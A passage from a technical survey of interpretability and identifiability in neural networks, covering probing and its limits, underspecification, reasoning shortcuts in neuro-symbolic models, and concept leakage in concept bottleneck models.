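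One such property is compression, which means discarding everything the label does not require. Appending $q$ adds information without changing a prediction, so a good classifier need not be compressed in the way engineers sometimes hope. Sevetlidis measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. In a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, appending 128 random numbers raised the effective rank from 15.9 to 38.7.

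Invariance can disappear in the same way. A representation is invariant to mirroring if a picture and its mirror image have the same representation. If $q$ is the brightness of the left half minus that of the right half, mirroring changes the new representation but not the predictions. In the same classifier, Sevetlidis appended a learned code for several alterations, including flips and rotations. A probe's accuracy at guessing which alteration a picture had undergone rose from 59 to 79 per cent.

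Correct predictions also do not show that a network has removed *nuisance* information, meaning information about things that should not affect the label. On a collection of images of household objects from four domains, such as clip art and photographs, a probe on the original hidden layer identified the domain with 67 per cent accuracy. Appending the domain to that layer raised the probe's accuracy to 100 per cent without changing the object classifier's predictions.

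The readability of a concept is just as easy to change. Sevetlidis trained a network to detect smiles and then trained probes to read 39 other recorded attributes from its hidden layer. He scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random picture with the attribute above a random picture without it. Appending an attribute to the hidden layer raised its AUC from an average of about 0.86 to 1. Appending a random number or a shuffled copy of the attribute made almost no difference.

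The perfect scores follow from the construction, so the scores before anything was appended are more informative. A linear probe on a network trained to detect smiles could already recognise glasses and baldness with an AUC of about 0.97. The head for a two-way decision uses only one direction of the representation, so most of this information can have little effect on its output. It may be left over from the network's earlier training on ImageNet.

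The construction refutes identifiability only if we allow the enlarged pair. Sevetlidis took some of the appended values from annotations, which a network that sees only pixels does not receive. But an ordinary network can compute from the pixels many quantities that its head does not use, and appending those works equally well.

### Readable information and used information

A probe on the enlarged smile classifier will find the glasses coordinate, even though the head never uses it. So information can be readable from a network without affecting its output.

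Early work on this subject addressed a different concern, that a probe might learn a task itself instead of revealing what the representation contains. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a *control task*, which assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

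A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task. A probe with its own hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. The two are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the second is much better at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second layer gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

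*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected to the design of the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. The task may therefore be too unlike real language to be a fair comparison. Researchers still use control tasks in adapted forms. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, the controls test whether a probe has only learned how far along a chain of reasoning a hidden state is.

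Even a very selective probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. For example, a linear probe needs only one weight to read the appended glasses coordinate. A probe's failure doesn't show that information is missing either, since *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe can miss structure that a nonlinear one recovers.

Researchers now show that a model uses information by changing its activations and observing the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, explain how this differs from probing, using a language model that refuses some requests. A successful probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer. If changing the layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, then the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. It may not be the only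 mechanism, and the effect may not extend to new kinds of prompt.

The usual experiment deletes the direction that the probe found and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this often fails to delete the information. Suppose a network stores a binary quantity $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$. Performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first copy, even though $y$ is still available, and stays the same if it reads the second, even though the network depends on $y$. So we can't infer from either result whether the network needs $y$.

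Jiang tested this on networks that track simple quantities, such as whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After he deleted one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. He then kept deleting directions and fitting new probes until no linear probe did better than chance, and ran the network without any of those directions. The accuracy of two pretrained models fell by 71 and 89 per cent in relative terms, compared with less than 3 per cent when he deleted the same number of random directions. In one model, deleting all the directions removed nearly all of the accuracy, although deleting a single one had reduced it by only 0.02 per cent.

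This is a much better test of use, though it may leave nonlinearly stored information intact. The effect of an intervention also depends on how the rest of the network responds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when researchers disable some of a language model's components, later components can partly compensate. A small effect may therefore understate how much the intact network relies on a component. A large effect shows that the component matters but not which computation it performs.

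How well a probe can read a variable from part of a network may not show whether that part affects the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the representation assigned to the objects with ones from another picture changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

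### Equally accurate, differently organised

Networks aren't normally trained by attaching a spare coordinate, so Sevetlidis also compared networks that had learned their representations through training. He used Waterbirds, a set of pictures labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", with either water or land in the background. The background is a nuisance variable, because a duck on land is still a waterbird.

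All the networks had the same pretrained architecture and a linear head, and he trained networks with each method using ten random seeds. One method was ordinary training, and the others added a narrow layer, a penalty on information about the input, a penalty on changes to the representation when the picture is altered, or an objective that draws together the representations of birds of the same type. For each seed, he selected the version of each method whose accuracy and loss on validation pictures were closest to those of the ordinary network.

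The table gives averages over the seeds. The worst group is whichever combination of bird and background the network classified least accurately. The background probe is linear, and its chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Background probe (%) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 35.7 |
| Narrow layer | 88.3 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 1.9 |
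| Information penalty | 88.8 | 54.5 | 85.5 | 1.8 |
| Alteration penalty | 89.0 | 63.1 | 89.3 | 20.8 |
| Same-type objective | 88.8 | 60.0 | 89.3 | 18.7 |

Test accuracy varied by little more than one point, but the effective rank varied by a factor of about twenty. Background information was harder to remove. A probe still identified the background 82 per cent of the time from representations spread over about two directions. Another method, designed specifically to remove the background, lowered the probe's score by less than half a point.

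Removing background information did not make the networks more reliable on difficult pictures either. The two methods with the lowest background scores also had the lowest worst-group accuracy. But that accuracy varied by about 8 to 12 points between seeds, so the differences between methods may be due to chance.

These networks are not exact examples of the criterion because, unlike the constructed pairs, they do not hold the predictor fixed. They have similar accuracy but make different predictions on some pictures, so some of their internal differences may accompany differences in prediction.

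### When the predictions differ after all

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues study networks that score alike on a test but behave differently elsewhere. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between networks. On heavily pixelated copies, it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

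The same thing happened with ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training. Their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The confidence levels of two of the networks were similarly reliable on pictures from the familiar cameras, but not on pictures from the new type.

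Better testing can reveal this problem in the ImageNet networks because they compute different functions. Two of them typically disagreed on 16 per cent of the ordinary test pictures, even though their accuracy was almost the same. But the smile classifiers with and without a glasses coordinate agree on every picture, including pixelated ones and those from a new camera, so no test of their predictions can tell them apart.

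The difference between those two classifiers can still affect later predictions if someone replaces the smile head with a new one trained on the same representation. For example, a new head for hiring decisions could use the glasses coordinate that the old head ignored.

### What training prefers

One reply is that inductive bias favours some of these hidden layers over others. In simple cases we can say exactly which solution training reaches. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a network with fixed random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. When many settings of the second layer fit the data perfectly, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

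A definite preference can still lead to different results, because the solution in this example depends on the random first layer. In the limit of very large networks, two draws of that layer give predictors with the same error on ordinary data, but a small shift in the inputs can greatly increase one predictor's error while barely changing the other's.

The training loss may also not depend on the property we care about. Suppose the head gives zero weight to a neuron in the last hidden layer. Changing the weights that feed this neuron then has no effect on the loss. With weight decay, those weights shrink towards zero, and so does the neuron's output. Without it, they keep their current values, including any left over from an earlier task. The loss is the same in both cases, but only the network trained without weight decay may still contain readable information about glasses.

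In the Waterbirds results, training fixed some properties of the hidden layer much more consistently than others. The background probe's score had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points across the ten ordinarily trained networks, so this procedure reliably left the background readable. The effective rank averaged 35.7 with a standard deviation of 18.9, so the same procedure did little to fix how widely the activations spread. An engineer who relies on training to produce a particular kind of hidden layer has to check each property separately.

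### Three ways to restore identifiability

One remedy is to allow fewer encoder–head pairs. Suppose we allow only heads that are *injective*, meaning that they never give two different representations the same prediction. Let $g$ be the operation of mirroring a picture. If $h(gx) = h(x)$, then certainly $f(gx) = f(x)$. Conversely, if $f(gx) = f(x)$, then

$$c(h(gx)) = c(h(x)),$$

and because $c$ is injective, $h(gx) = h(x)$. Within this class, the representation is invariant to mirroring exactly when the predictions are, and anyone can check the predictions. The appended coordinate is no longer a counterexample, because a head that ignores it gives $(u, v)$ and $(u, v')$ the same prediction and is therefore not injective.

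Requiring the head to be injective is a demanding restriction. A head that turns linear scores into probabilities for $C$ classes depends on at most $C-1$ directions, so it can be injective on the whole space of representations only if that space has at most $C-1$ coordinates. A smile classifier has two classes, so its representation could have only one coordinate. An injective head also makes the hidden layer less interesting to study, because two pictures with the same predicted probabilities must then have the same representation.

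Milder restrictions are enough if they never allow two hidden layers that produce the same classifier but differ in the property. For instance, an architecture can guarantee that mirroring a picture never changes its representation. A narrow layer gives no such guarantee about nuisance information, as the Waterbirds networks show.

Alternatively, we can keep the full class and specify a *selection rule*, which picks one encoder–head pair for each predictor. The predictor and the rule together then determine the property. Zhou and Klindt's minimum-energy requirement is part of such a rule. The reply about training is, in effect, that gradient descent supplies the rule, but nobody can write that rule down for a large network, and it may pick a different pair when the seed changes. Repeated training runs can show whether a property is stable, but not why, or whether it would remain stable under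 a different procedure.

The remaining option is to observe more than predictions. The criterion concerns what someone can infer from outside, but an engineer with access to the activations can examine the layer directly. If the original layer $h$ does not already reveal glasses perfectly, a probe trained on pictures with and without glasses distinguishes it from $h^q$. The engineer can then delete the extra coordinate to show that the smile head doesn't use it.

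Such measurements have to match the claims they support. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) probed a speech model and could identify the speaker with 94.5 per cent balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. They point out that these scores don't establish which of the two contributes more to the representation. To compare contributions, they reverse the probe, predicting the activations from several recorded features and measuring how much worse the prediction becomes when they leave one out. They acknowledge that this method can't show which features the model uses in its computations, since it involves no intervention.

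All these measurements need recorded values of the property. People can easily label whether a picture shows glasses, but a probe for truth needs statements that somebody already knows to be true or false.

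## Concepts learned only from the answers they imply

Another way to restrict the head is to write it by hand. In a *neuro-symbolic* model, a neural network maps an input to named concepts, and fixed rules then derive the answer from them. Such a model might read two handwritten digits and add them, or detect what is on the road and apply the traffic rules. Labelling every concept is expensive, so engineers usually label only the answers, which leaves the concepts as latent variables.

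Rules don't always determine what a model's concepts mean. A model may be able to apply a rule that mentions pedestrians without detecting pedestrians. The rules would determine the concepts if they were injective, meaning that each answer followed from only one combination of concepts, but most useful rules are not. For example, a sum of 9 can come from 4 and 5 or from 3 and 6.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a *reasoning shortcut* as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true assignment. One of the systems they tested, DeepProbLog, calculates the probability of an answer $y$ by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations $c$ that imply it:

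$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,\text{ implies }\, y} p(c \mid x).$$

For two digits that add up to 9, training therefore rewards the network for the total probability of (0, 9), (1, 8) and so on up to (9, 0), and (3, 6) counts as much as (4, 5). The other two systems use the rules differently. The *semantic loss* penalises concepts that contradict the label, while a separate neural layer predicts the answer. *Logic tensor networks* replace true and false with degrees of truth. For networks that assign one combination of concepts to each input with certainty, all three systems have exactly the same shortcuts.

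### Adding two digits

Suppose the same network classifies each of the two pictures separately, and the training labels give only the sum of the two digits, not the digits themselves. Let $c(a)$ be the digit the network outputs for a picture of $a$. If the training data contain every pair of digits, they include two pictures of $a$ with the label $2a$. A network that fits the labels must then satisfy $2c(a) = 2a$, so $c(a) = a$ for every digit.

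Now suppose that 2 and 4 only ever appear with 3 and 5. A network that reads 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 3 as 2 and 5 as 4 gets every sum right:

| Pictures | Label | Network's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 + 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 7 | 3 + 4 |
| 4 and 3 | 7 | 5 + 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 + 4 |

Let $e(a) = c(a) - a$ be the error in reading $a$. The sum for a pair $a, b$ is correct exactly when $e(a) + e(b) = 0$. If the network reads 2 as 3, it must therefore read 3 as 2 and 5 as 4, and then 4 as 5. The error for 2 determines all four readings, and it can be any integer from −2 to 3 if every reading must stay between 0 and 9. This gives six possible ways to read the digits, five of which get all four wrong.

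A single new kind of pair can correct the errors, which more pictures of the same pairs cannot do. For example, a pair of 2s with the sum 4 forces $e(2) = 0$, which also corrects the other three digits. A 2 paired with a 4 also works, because their errors are equal and must now cancel. In general, nonzero errors remain possible if we can divide the digits into two groups such that every training pair has one digit from each.

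A real network is unlikely to get every sum right, and a small error rate in the answers can hide a larger one in the concepts. Suppose the answer is the larger of the two digits instead of their sum. Pairs of the same digit still identify every digit in principle. But a network that reads every 0 as 1 gives a wrong answer only when both pictures show a 0. If all digits are equally common and the pictures are drawn independently, the network is wrong on only 1 per cent of pairs while misreading a tenth of all pictures. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), restates a bound by Wang and colleagues (2023) that covers such cases. When one network reads $k$ objects separately, and $k$ copies of a value give a different answer for each value, a small answer error $\epsilon$ limits the concept error to the order of $\epsilon^{1/k}$.

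### The parity of three bits

In other tasks, shortcuts exist even when the data contain every combination of concepts. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, use three-bit inputs labelled by whether the number of ones is even or odd. Of the eight combinations, four have an even number of ones (000, 011, 101, 110) and four have an odd number.

A single network reads all three bits together, so it can map each true combination to any combination. The label is correct as long as even combinations map to even ones and odd to odd. Each of the eight true combinations then has four possible destinations, which gives $4^8 = 65{,}536$ maps, only one of which maps every combination to itself.

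Engineers sometimes add a *reconstruction* requirement that a second network be able to rebuild the input from the concepts. Two different inputs then cannot share the same concepts. The four even combinations can still be permuted among themselves in $4! = 24$ ways, and so can the four odd ones, which leaves $24 \times 24 = 576$ maps. In a small experiment, Marconato, Teso and Passerini trained networks with and without reconstruction, and shortcuts appeared in both cases.

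Labels on the bits themselves reduce the count much further. If every input also carries a label for its first bit, each true combination can map only to the two combinations with the same first bit and parity, so $2^8 = 256$ maps remain. With reconstruction, the combinations form four pairs whose members can be swapped, which leaves $2^4 = 16$ maps. If the first two bits have labels, parity determines the third.

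| Bits labelled on every input | Maps that fit the labels | Maps that also allow reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 576 |
| First | 256 | 16 |
| First and second | 1 | 1 |

The third bit is identifiable without being labelled because the parity rule supplies the missing information, as independence did for the last of the five linear factors.

An engineer could instead label all three bits, but only for some combinations. Marconato and colleagues show that each fully labelled combination divides the count by four. Labelling one even and one odd combination leaves $4^6 = 4{,}096$ maps. Ruling out every shortcut requires labelling all eight combinations, or three even and three odd ones if the network must also allow reconstruction. This quickly becomes impractical with more concepts, since ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. So many labels are needed because an unrestricted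 network can learn the labelled combinations without applying what it has learned to the others.

### Counting shortcuts

The same reasoning works for any fixed rules. Write $\beta(g)$ for the answer that the rules give for a combination of true concepts $g$, and let $\alpha$ be a map from true combinations to learned ones. Marconato and colleagues prove that the number of deterministic solutions with the best possible fit is the number of maps $\alpha$ that the network can represent and that satisfy

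$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training distribution.}$$

The correct map always satisfies this condition, and all the others are shortcuts.

The theorem assumes that the concepts and some irrelevant details of style, such as handwriting, together determine the input, and that anyone could in principle recover both from it. It also assumes that the rules are correct and give exactly one answer for each combination of concepts, that the model has the right list of concepts, and that training data is unlimited. These assumptions suit digits well but street scenes less well, since a lorry may hide a pedestrian completely.

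If $M$ combinations imply the same answer and the network is unrestricted, that answer contributes a factor of $M^M$ to the number of maps that fit the answers. Ten pairs of digits sum to 9, which gives a factor of ten billion. Multiplying the factors for all sums from 0 to 18 gives about $5 \times 10^{78}$ maps for a network that reads both digits together, even if it was trained on all 100 pairs. If the network reads each digit separately, the pairs of identical digits leave only one possible map.

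A network can also hedge, for example by giving equal probability to 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 whenever the sum is 9. In DeepProbLog, any mixture of perfectly fitting maps also fits perfectly, so a second such map adds infinitely many solutions if the network can represent the mixtures. A theorem by Bortolotti and colleagues (2025), restated in the 2026 overview, says that removing all the deterministic shortcuts also removes the mixed ones. The theorem assumes that hedging between combinations with different answers makes the model less certain of its answer. This is true of DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, but only of some versions of logic tensor networks.

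The count depends only on the task and the types of network allowed, so engineers can estimate it before training. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool, countrss, that turns the condition on $\alpha$ into a logical formula and approximates the number of its solutions. It assumes the network processes each concept separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large. A 2026 procedure by Takemura and colleagues instead checks whether the rules and data allow any shortcut. Neither method can determine how likely training is to end in a shortcut, because inductive bias may favour some maps over others.

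### How well the repairs worked

Marconato and colleagues first tested tasks in which the training data contained every combination. For each of their three systems, they trained networks until 30 had fitted the answers almost perfectly, then checked the concepts those networks had learned. On the parity of three bits, every network had learned a shortcut. On digit addition, 97 per cent of the DeepProbLog networks, 83 per cent of those trained with the semantic loss and all the logic tensor networks had learned one. Inductive bias had often given Shu and colleagues the generators they wanted, but it helped little here.

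They then changed the architecture to process each digit or bit separately, and the share of shortcuts fell to zero in both tasks and all three systems. The argument from doubles predicts this result for digits. For parity, a network that processes every bit in the same way must either identify all of them correctly or swap 0 and 1 in all of them. Swapping all three bits changes the parity, so it gives the wrong answer. With two bits, the swap would preserve parity and the shortcut would remain possible.

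Processing the digits separately is not enough to ensure that a network identifies them correctly when the data omit some pairs. In a second experiment, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. With these pairs, a network can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every sum right. The table shows how well each system identified the digits, as an F1 score with a maximum of 100. All the networks processed the digits separately, and the entropy term encourages a network to use all ten digits equally often.

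| Added to the labels for sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Some digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and digit labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy term and digit labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Without modification, the three systems scored 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 on the sums, so two of them added almost perfectly while misreading nearly every digit. A sum with misread digits is correct only if the errors cancel, so misreading one digit forces a system to misread the digits paired with it, and then the digits paired with those.

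Reconstruction alone did not help because, according to the theory, it rules out only maps that merge different digits. A shortcut that swaps digits preserves all the information, so reconstruction cannot exclude it. Nor does reconstruction exclude any of the six readings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the earlier example.

Why digit labels failed on their own is harder to explain from the count, since labels can only remove shortcuts. Training may not have reached the best solution, which could be part of the reason. DeepProbLog's score for sums stayed at about 85 with labels alone but rose to 95 with all three additions. The semantic loss improved least from the full combination. Marconato and colleagues attribute this to its separate answer layer, which makes the system more flexible.

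A second task that uses the same concepts provides more information, because the correct map must then satisfy both sets of rules. In an experiment with just three pairs of digits, networks trained only on sums had concept scores of zero. Those trained only on products scored between 38 and 78, and those trained on both scored between 98 and 100 in all three systems.

How much a second task helps depends on the task. The sum $s$ and product $p$ of two numbers determine the pair, as the solutions of $t^2 - st + p = 0$, but not its order. Suppose the training data contain only the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). The 2026 overview claims that labelling the sum and product of each pair leaves only the correct reading, but a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the correct sum, 9, and product, 20. Labelling the sum and whether the first digit is larger isn't enough either, since reading 4 as 3 and 5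 as 6 gives the same labels. With all three labels, only the correct reading remains, because the sum and product fix the two digits in each pair and the comparison fixes their order.

Other repairs try to get more use out of a few concept labels. *Prototype* methods classify new inputs by their similarity to a few labelled examples of each concept. According to Marconato and colleagues, Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that one labelled example per concept can reduce the number of shortcuts as much as labelling every example. The proof assumes that each concept already forms a separate cluster in the network's representation, which is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for a concept like "the road is clear". Engineers could also use a large vision-language model to label the concepts, but the overview cites work from 2025 in which such models made mistakes about basic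 visual concepts.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Suppose a car must stop whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian ahead, and may otherwise go. Three of the four combinations of these two concepts imply "stop", so an unrestricted network can learn any of $3^3 = 27$ maps from the true concepts to its predicted ones and still always give the right action. One of these maps outputs "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". A car that uses this map is as safe as one with the correct concepts, as long as the rule stays the same.

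Marconato and colleagues then imagine reusing the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. Under the new rule, the ambulance goes unless there is a pedestrian. Since the network never outputs "pedestrian", the ambulance drives on when somebody is crossing. A network that outputs "pedestrian" for both concepts would instead stop the ambulance at every red light, which is inconvenient but much less dangerous. The training data give no reason to prefer one of these networks to the other.

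The error also affects checks that use the learned concepts. An engineer might use formal methods to prove that the car stops whenever its network outputs "pedestrian". The proof would succeed even if the network never output "pedestrian", so it would not show that the car stops for people on the road. The car's explanations would also be wrong, because it would attribute its stop for a pedestrian to a red light.

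Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a light cannot be red and green at once. If the training pictures include pedestrians at green lights, and the network detects green lights correctly, it can no longer output "red light" for those pedestrians. But when a pedestrian crosses at a red light, the network can still satisfy both rules by outputting "red light" alone. This is the situation in which the ambulance needs to detect the pedestrian.

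Processing the two concepts separately would remove the confusion. If the output for "red light" depended only on the light and the output for "pedestrian" only on the people, the stopping rule would force both to be correct. For digits, engineers do this by splitting the input into two images. In a street scene, something must first locate the people and the lights, which requires either annotated boxes or another network that can also make mistakes.

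The ambulance is a thought experiment, but Marconato and colleagues also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes from the BDD-OIA dataset. The model used 21 yes-or-no concepts to choose among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
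| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action labels, concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Without concept labels, the network sometimes mapped all the true concept combinations behind an action to the same learned combination. Renaming the learned concepts cannot undo this, because the distinctions between the true combinations are lost. Concept labels raised the concept score by about 21 points but lowered the action score by about three, so an engineer who compared the models only by action score would choose the one with the worse concepts.

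Shortcuts explain only part of the shortfall in the first row. Even the network trained only on concept labels scored 60.3 on the concepts, which suggests that the concepts are hard to recognise or badly annotated. The annotations for left turns, at least, were often wrong. The 21-point gain from concept labels is therefore a better guide to the effect of shortcuts than the distance from a perfect score.

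For agents that learn by trial and error, the harm from a shortcut likewise depends on how the learned concepts are used later. The overview describes a 2024 study by Umili and colleagues in which an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before reaching a door. The task treats the two objects alike, so the agent can swap their names without losing any reward. The swap does no harm until the agent gets a new task that needs only the gem.

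### Expressing the ambiguity as uncertainty

If an engineer can't remove every shortcut, the model can at least be uncertain about the concepts that the answers leave open. In the example with six possible readings, it would spread its probability for a picture of a 2 over the digits from 0 to 5. In the driving example, it would be certain that a pedestrian or a red light was there, but uncertain which. The overview reports that neuro-symbolic models instead tend to be very confident, even about concepts they have wrong.

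One obstacle is that many of these models predict each concept independently, which makes the calculations faster. Suppose a model is given pictures of two bits, 1 and 0, labelled only as different. The two possible readings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the model should give each a probability of one half. If it predicts the bits independently, it can best express this uncertainty by giving each bit a probability of one half of being 1. But then (0, 0) and (1, 1) also get a quarter each, so half the probability goes to readings that contradict the label. Van Krieken and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for most kinds of rules, predicting concepts independently conflicts with representing uncertainty correctly.

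The 2024 method *bears* avoids the problem by training several networks and averaging their outputs. Each network predicts concepts independently, but an extra term in the training objective pushes the networks towards different shortcuts. One might output "red light" for pedestrians while another outputs "pedestrian" for red lights. Their average is uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. According to Marconato and colleagues, five to ten networks are enough in practice.

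The extra term matters because ordinary training might lead all the networks to the same shortcut. If no shortcuts exist, networks that fit the answers perfectly must agree about the concepts, so disagreement between such networks proves that the answers don't fully determine the concepts. Agreement is much weaker evidence that no shortcuts exist, since networks can all learn the same one, as the ten networks did when they measured white pixels instead of width.

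NeSyDM, published in 2026, needs only one network. It begins with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps, so its output for one concept can depend on those it has already revealed. For the two bits, it can first choose 1 or 0 for one picture with equal probability and then give the other picture the opposite value. The overview reports that it matches or improves on *bears* in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and how well it identifies concepts in unfamiliar data.

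Uncertainty shows where a label would be most useful, though it doesn't correct the concept itself. The overview describes experiments in which people labelled the concepts *bears* was least certain about. This removed shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary model's confidence. For the six readings of 2, 3, 4 and 5, one labelled picture of any of these digits is enough to identify all four. That depends on the rules of addition being fixed, and a model that also learns its rules can have vastly more shortcuts.

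## Concept bottleneck models with some concepts labelled

Nobody has a rule for telling 200 species of bird apart that is as exact as the rules of addition, but birdwatchers can list the features they look for. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore label the concepts and let the model learn the rule. Their encoder $g$ turns an input $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each annotated concept, such as black wings. A learned head $f$ predicts the class from those numbers alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$.

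There are three ways to train such a model. In *independent* training, the encoder learns to predict the concept labels, while the head learns to predict the class from the true concepts. In *sequential* training, the encoder learns first and the head then learns from the encoder's outputs, errors included. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concepts}},$$

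where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept labels matter.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. For the X-rays, the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs. For the birds, it uses 112 yes-or-no attributes. The table compares the results with those of a standard network trained without concepts. That network's concept error was measured with linear probes.

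| Training | Error in knee grade (root mean square) | Wrong species (%) | Wrong bird concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Standard | 0.441 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

### Correcting a concept by hand

The bottleneck's main advantage is that a person can edit it. If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, she can change that one number, and the head will produce a new grade. Such an *intervention* changes the model's reading of the X-ray, so it doesn't show what would happen if a patient's bone spur were removed.

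Koh and colleagues simulated interventions by replacing predicted concepts with annotated ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error in knee grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model gave the best results, because its head had learned from true concepts. But a joint model trained on the X-rays with $\lambda = 0.01$ became slightly worse when given the true concepts.

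### How a correct concept can carry something else

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings and differ only in eye colour, which nobody labelled. A head that receives only the true value of "black wings" can't tell them apart. Its class loss is at least $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms).

Now let the encoder output 0.99 for black wings when the eyes are red and 0.90 when they are brown. Both numbers mean "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect. The average concept loss is

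$$-\tfrac12(\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.90) \approx 0.06 \text{ nats}.$$

A head that separates values above 0.945 from those below can then reduce the class loss almost to zero. Joint training therefore favours this encoder over one that always outputs 1, unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 12. This is *concept leakage*, in which a concept's output contains information that the concept itself does not.

Even a larger $\lambda$ does not rule out leakage, because the encoder can use a smaller gap and the head can magnify it. The table shows the weight the head must give the concept to assign the species a probability of 99 per cent. Some heads take probabilities as input, and others take *logits*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

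| Outputs for red and brown eyes | Average concept loss (nats) | Weight on probability | Weight on logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 0.058 | 102 | 3.8 |
| 0.999 and 0.990 | 0.0055 | 1,021 | 4.0 |
| 0.9999 and 0.9990 | 0.00055 | 10,211 | 4.0 |

A head needs enormous weights to exploit a tiny gap if its inputs are probabilities, but not if they are logits. Training may never reach such weights. The joint bird model used logits and $\lambda = 0.01$, so some of its advantage over the other two bottlenecks may come from leakage.

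If a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black and sets the output to 1, the output no longer encodes eye colour, so the head predicts the red-eyed species for every such bird. Its accuracy on these pictures falls from 100 to 50 per cent, even though the model and the birdwatcher were both right about the wings.

### Leakage that training did not reward

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced leakage to joint training. When using one concept at a time, joint models predicted the class better than the true concept allowed, while independent and sequential models, whose encoders learn without any information about the class, did about as well as the true concept.

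But this separation isn't always enough. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a sequential model to classify the rest as odd or even. The model's only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so both were false for every picture and contained no information about the class. The head still reached 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 for guessing.

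The encoder's outputs varied slightly with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and this was enough to separate many odd digits from even ones. This variation is a training error here, since the best output is always zero. But when a picture is blurred, even a perfect encoder should output an intermediate probability, which may give the head information about the picture besides the concept.

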